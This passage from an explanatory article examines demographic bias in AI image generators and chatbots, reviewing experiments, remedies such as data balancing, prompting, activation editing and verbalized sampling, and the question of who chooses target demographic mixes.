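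People who had seen only men gave higher estimates than that separate group, and people who had seen the balanced set gave lower ones. In a similar experiment on race, a varied set lowered estimates of how many chefs, dietitians or journalists are White, but an all-White set made no significant difference. Telling people that the pictures came from AI, or from an artist, made no difference in either case.

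This is good evidence that six pictures can shift what people believe about a job, at least for a minute or two. It is weaker evidence about ordinary viewing, because participants had to note the apparent gender and race of each person before they gave their estimates, which most people scrolling past a picture don't do. The researchers also didn't ask again later to see whether the shift lasted.

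They describe the lower estimates as a reduction in bias, but a lower estimate is an improvement only if the person had been guessing too high. Someone who correctly believes that a third of judges are women might see a perfectly balanced set of pictures and raise their estimate to 45%, making it less accurate.

### Remedies for chatbots

Much of the evidence on chatbots comes from experiments that weren't designed to test remedies for stereotyped portrayals, but it is still quite useful for judging what each remedy could achieve.

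One way to balance training text is to add a copy of each sentence with the gender reversed, so that "she" becomes "he" and "policeman" becomes "policewoman". Every job would then appear equally often with each sex, which would remove real differences between jobs along with false ones. It would also create errors. For example, the copy of a sentence about the first woman on the US Supreme Court would describe the first man.

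Balanced pretraining text may not produce a balanced chatbot either, because later training can shift the result. If post-training raised the odds of a female character as much as it did in OLMo 3, the base model would have to make only about 14% of its judges women for the chatbot to make 34% of them women. A developer who wants a particular result therefore has to measure the finished chatbot as well.

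Instructions are the simplest remedy, since they only add words to the prompt. But telling a chatbot to avoid stereotypes doesn't specify how much it should adjust. When Andrew and Montalbano prompted ChatGPT 3.5 to consider sickle cell disease in other groups, for example, the share of Black patients went from too high to far too low. Even an exact instruction to make 34% of judges women is hard to follow, because a chatbot that writes one story at a time has no count of the women in other users' stories.

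Giving a model relevant facts about a person may reduce unequal treatment more than a general instruction does. Fuentes and Mueller measured how strongly three small models internally associated a user with expertise. Adding the user's occupation to the prompt generally narrowed the differences between demographic groups in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, but often widened them in Gemma 2 9B.

Preference training could reduce a surplus of women if raters or an automatic scorer gave slightly lower rewards to stories with female characters, but a uniform change would also reduce the share of women in jobs where they are already rare. The OLMo 7B chatbot made roughly 75% of its legal workers women. Lowering that share to 34% would mean cutting the odds that a legal worker is a woman to about a sixth. The same cut would take a job with 10% women down to 2%. The reward would therefore have to differ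 by job, and a rater who sees one story at a time can't tell whether the model writes too many female lawyers overall.

A more direct approach is to edit the numbers that a model computes as it reads. Researchers can find a direction for gender as Fuentes and Mueller found theirs for expertise, by comparing texts about women with texts about men. If ***u*** is that direction scaled to length 1 and ***h*** is the model's current state, the edit is:

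***h***′ = ***h*** − (***h*** · ***u***)***u***

Some remedies remove a component of a model, and the rest of the model then has to work without it. Similarly, debiasVL removes gender from the text prompt that guides an image generator. This sometimes made the pictures nearly all one sex, possibly because the generator draws whichever sex is its default when the prompt doesn't indicate one.

Fuentes and Mueller took their hiring test from Karvonen and Marks (2025), which they cite as evidence that a model can link demographic groups with social roles internally while its answers look harmless. In this test, Fuentes and Mueller's edits had large effects but were not selective. Subtracting a second version of the expertise direction cut the share of applicants that Llama 3 8B would hire from 95.3% to 2.7%. An edit meant to treat groups alike could succeed by making the model reject nearly everyone,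 so a trial has to report how well the model still does its job.

The last approach changes how answers are selected without changing the model. Chatbots can often describe a distribution that their own answers don't follow. In verbalized sampling, the method that gave Zhang, Yu and colleagues' paper its name, the chatbot writes several possible answers with a probability for each. Ordinary software can then pick one at random, weighted by those probabilities. If the chatbot gives a woman judge a probability of 34%, then 34 of every 100 stories will have one, give or take nine.

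This method would suit portrayals well because the chatbot can consider the context before it assigns the probabilities. For a judge on the US Supreme Court in 1900, it could put the probability of a woman at zero. The method requires extra text, which is short if the chatbot lists only one-line character sketches and long if it writes five whole stories. It also depends on the stated probabilities being accurate. If the chatbot wrongly states that most food stamp recipients are Black, its portrayals will repeat the error.

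### How a fix can pass on average and fail on judges

Suppose an image generator shows women as 2% of pilots, 3% of judges and 70% of receptionists. Its developer adds a correction that uses a table of job titles, which omits "judge", and adjusts the correction until women's average share matches their share of the workforce.

| Job | Real share of women | Before | After | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
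| Pilot | 10% | 2% | 31% | +21 |
| Judge | 34% | 3% | 3% | −31 |
| Receptionist | 90% | 70% | 100% | +10 |
| Average | 45% | 25% | 45% | 0 |

After the fix, the generator still shows almost no female judges, even though the average gap is zero and a company could truthfully say that it shows women at the same rate as the real workforce. The ordering has also got worse, because the pictures now show a larger share of women among pilots than among judges. Kendall's tau has fallen from 1 to 0.33.

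Shen and colleagues' test showed a similar pattern for age. Their target was 25% older people in every job. The uncorrected generator's average was already fairly close, at 20.2%, but it drew every senator as old and hardly any older people in many other jobs, so the standard deviation between jobs was 26.3 points. The correction raised the average slightly, to 24.8%, and cut the standard deviation to 9.1 points. Most of the improvement was therefore in the variation between jobs, which the averages don't show.

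A trial that aims for realistic portrayals should therefore include several kinds of request:

| Check | Example | Result to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Level | "A judge" | About 34% women for the United States |
| Ordering | Pilots, judges and receptionists | The same order as in the workforce |
| New prompts | "A successful person", or a job the developers never used | An improvement similar to that for familiar prompts |
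| Group membership that matters | US patients with sickle cell disease | Mostly Black patients, but not all |
| History | German soldiers in 1943 | People who fit the time and place |
| Explicit requests | "A Black teacher in a classroom" | What the user asked for |

If the target is an even split, the first two checks need different numbers, but the others don't change much. Testers should also measure traits that the fix wasn't meant to change, such as age. They should try more than one guidance scale, because a fix that works at the developer's setting may not work at the setting used in someone else's app.

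### Who chooses the target

Any correction needs a target demographic mix, and people disagree about what it should be. OpenAI used the world's population as the target for DALL·E 2. For DALL·E 3, it accepted that its default might not match the makeup of "every, or even any" culture or place. A critic can reasonably object that a few companies are deciding what judges, soldiers and poor people should look like, sometimes without telling anyone. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute told New Scientist that such secrecy makes it hard for the public to assess these models.

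Researchers often leave it to others to decide what mix of people a generator should show. *FairGen* (2025) describes a method for making a generator's pictures match any chosen mix, but treats the question of which mix is fair as out of scope. Friedrich and colleagues leave the choice to the user, who might want to match the real workforce, split the groups evenly, or temporarily over-represent an under-represented group in an advertisement. This works for someone with a particular purpose, but most people never change a default, so the company's choice will still determine the mix in most pictures.

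Leaving an image generator uncorrected is also a choice about what share of the judges it draws are women. That share depends on which pictures were on the web, how people captioned them and which guidance scale the developer picked. Nobody would propose 3% as the right target, but a company that knows its generator produces that figure and releases it anyway has accepted that result.

This reply shows that no option is neutral, but not that every correction is an improvement. Gemini's images of soldiers were worse than what a generator without a correction would probably have drawn. An arbitrary default also differs from a hidden decision, because users who know that a generator copies the web can at least guess which way it errs.

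A developer doesn't always have to settle the disagreement about targets before starting to correct a model's output. Bloomberg's figure of 3% women among judges is too low whether the target is the real share of 34% or an even split, and OLMo 7B's figure of roughly 75% women in legal jobs is too high by both standards. The developer has to choose when the output falls between the two targets. In Gupta and Brown's small test, GPT-image-1 drew 65% of nurses as women, against 87% in the real workforce. Matching the workforce would mean drawing more women, while an even split would mean drawing fewer.
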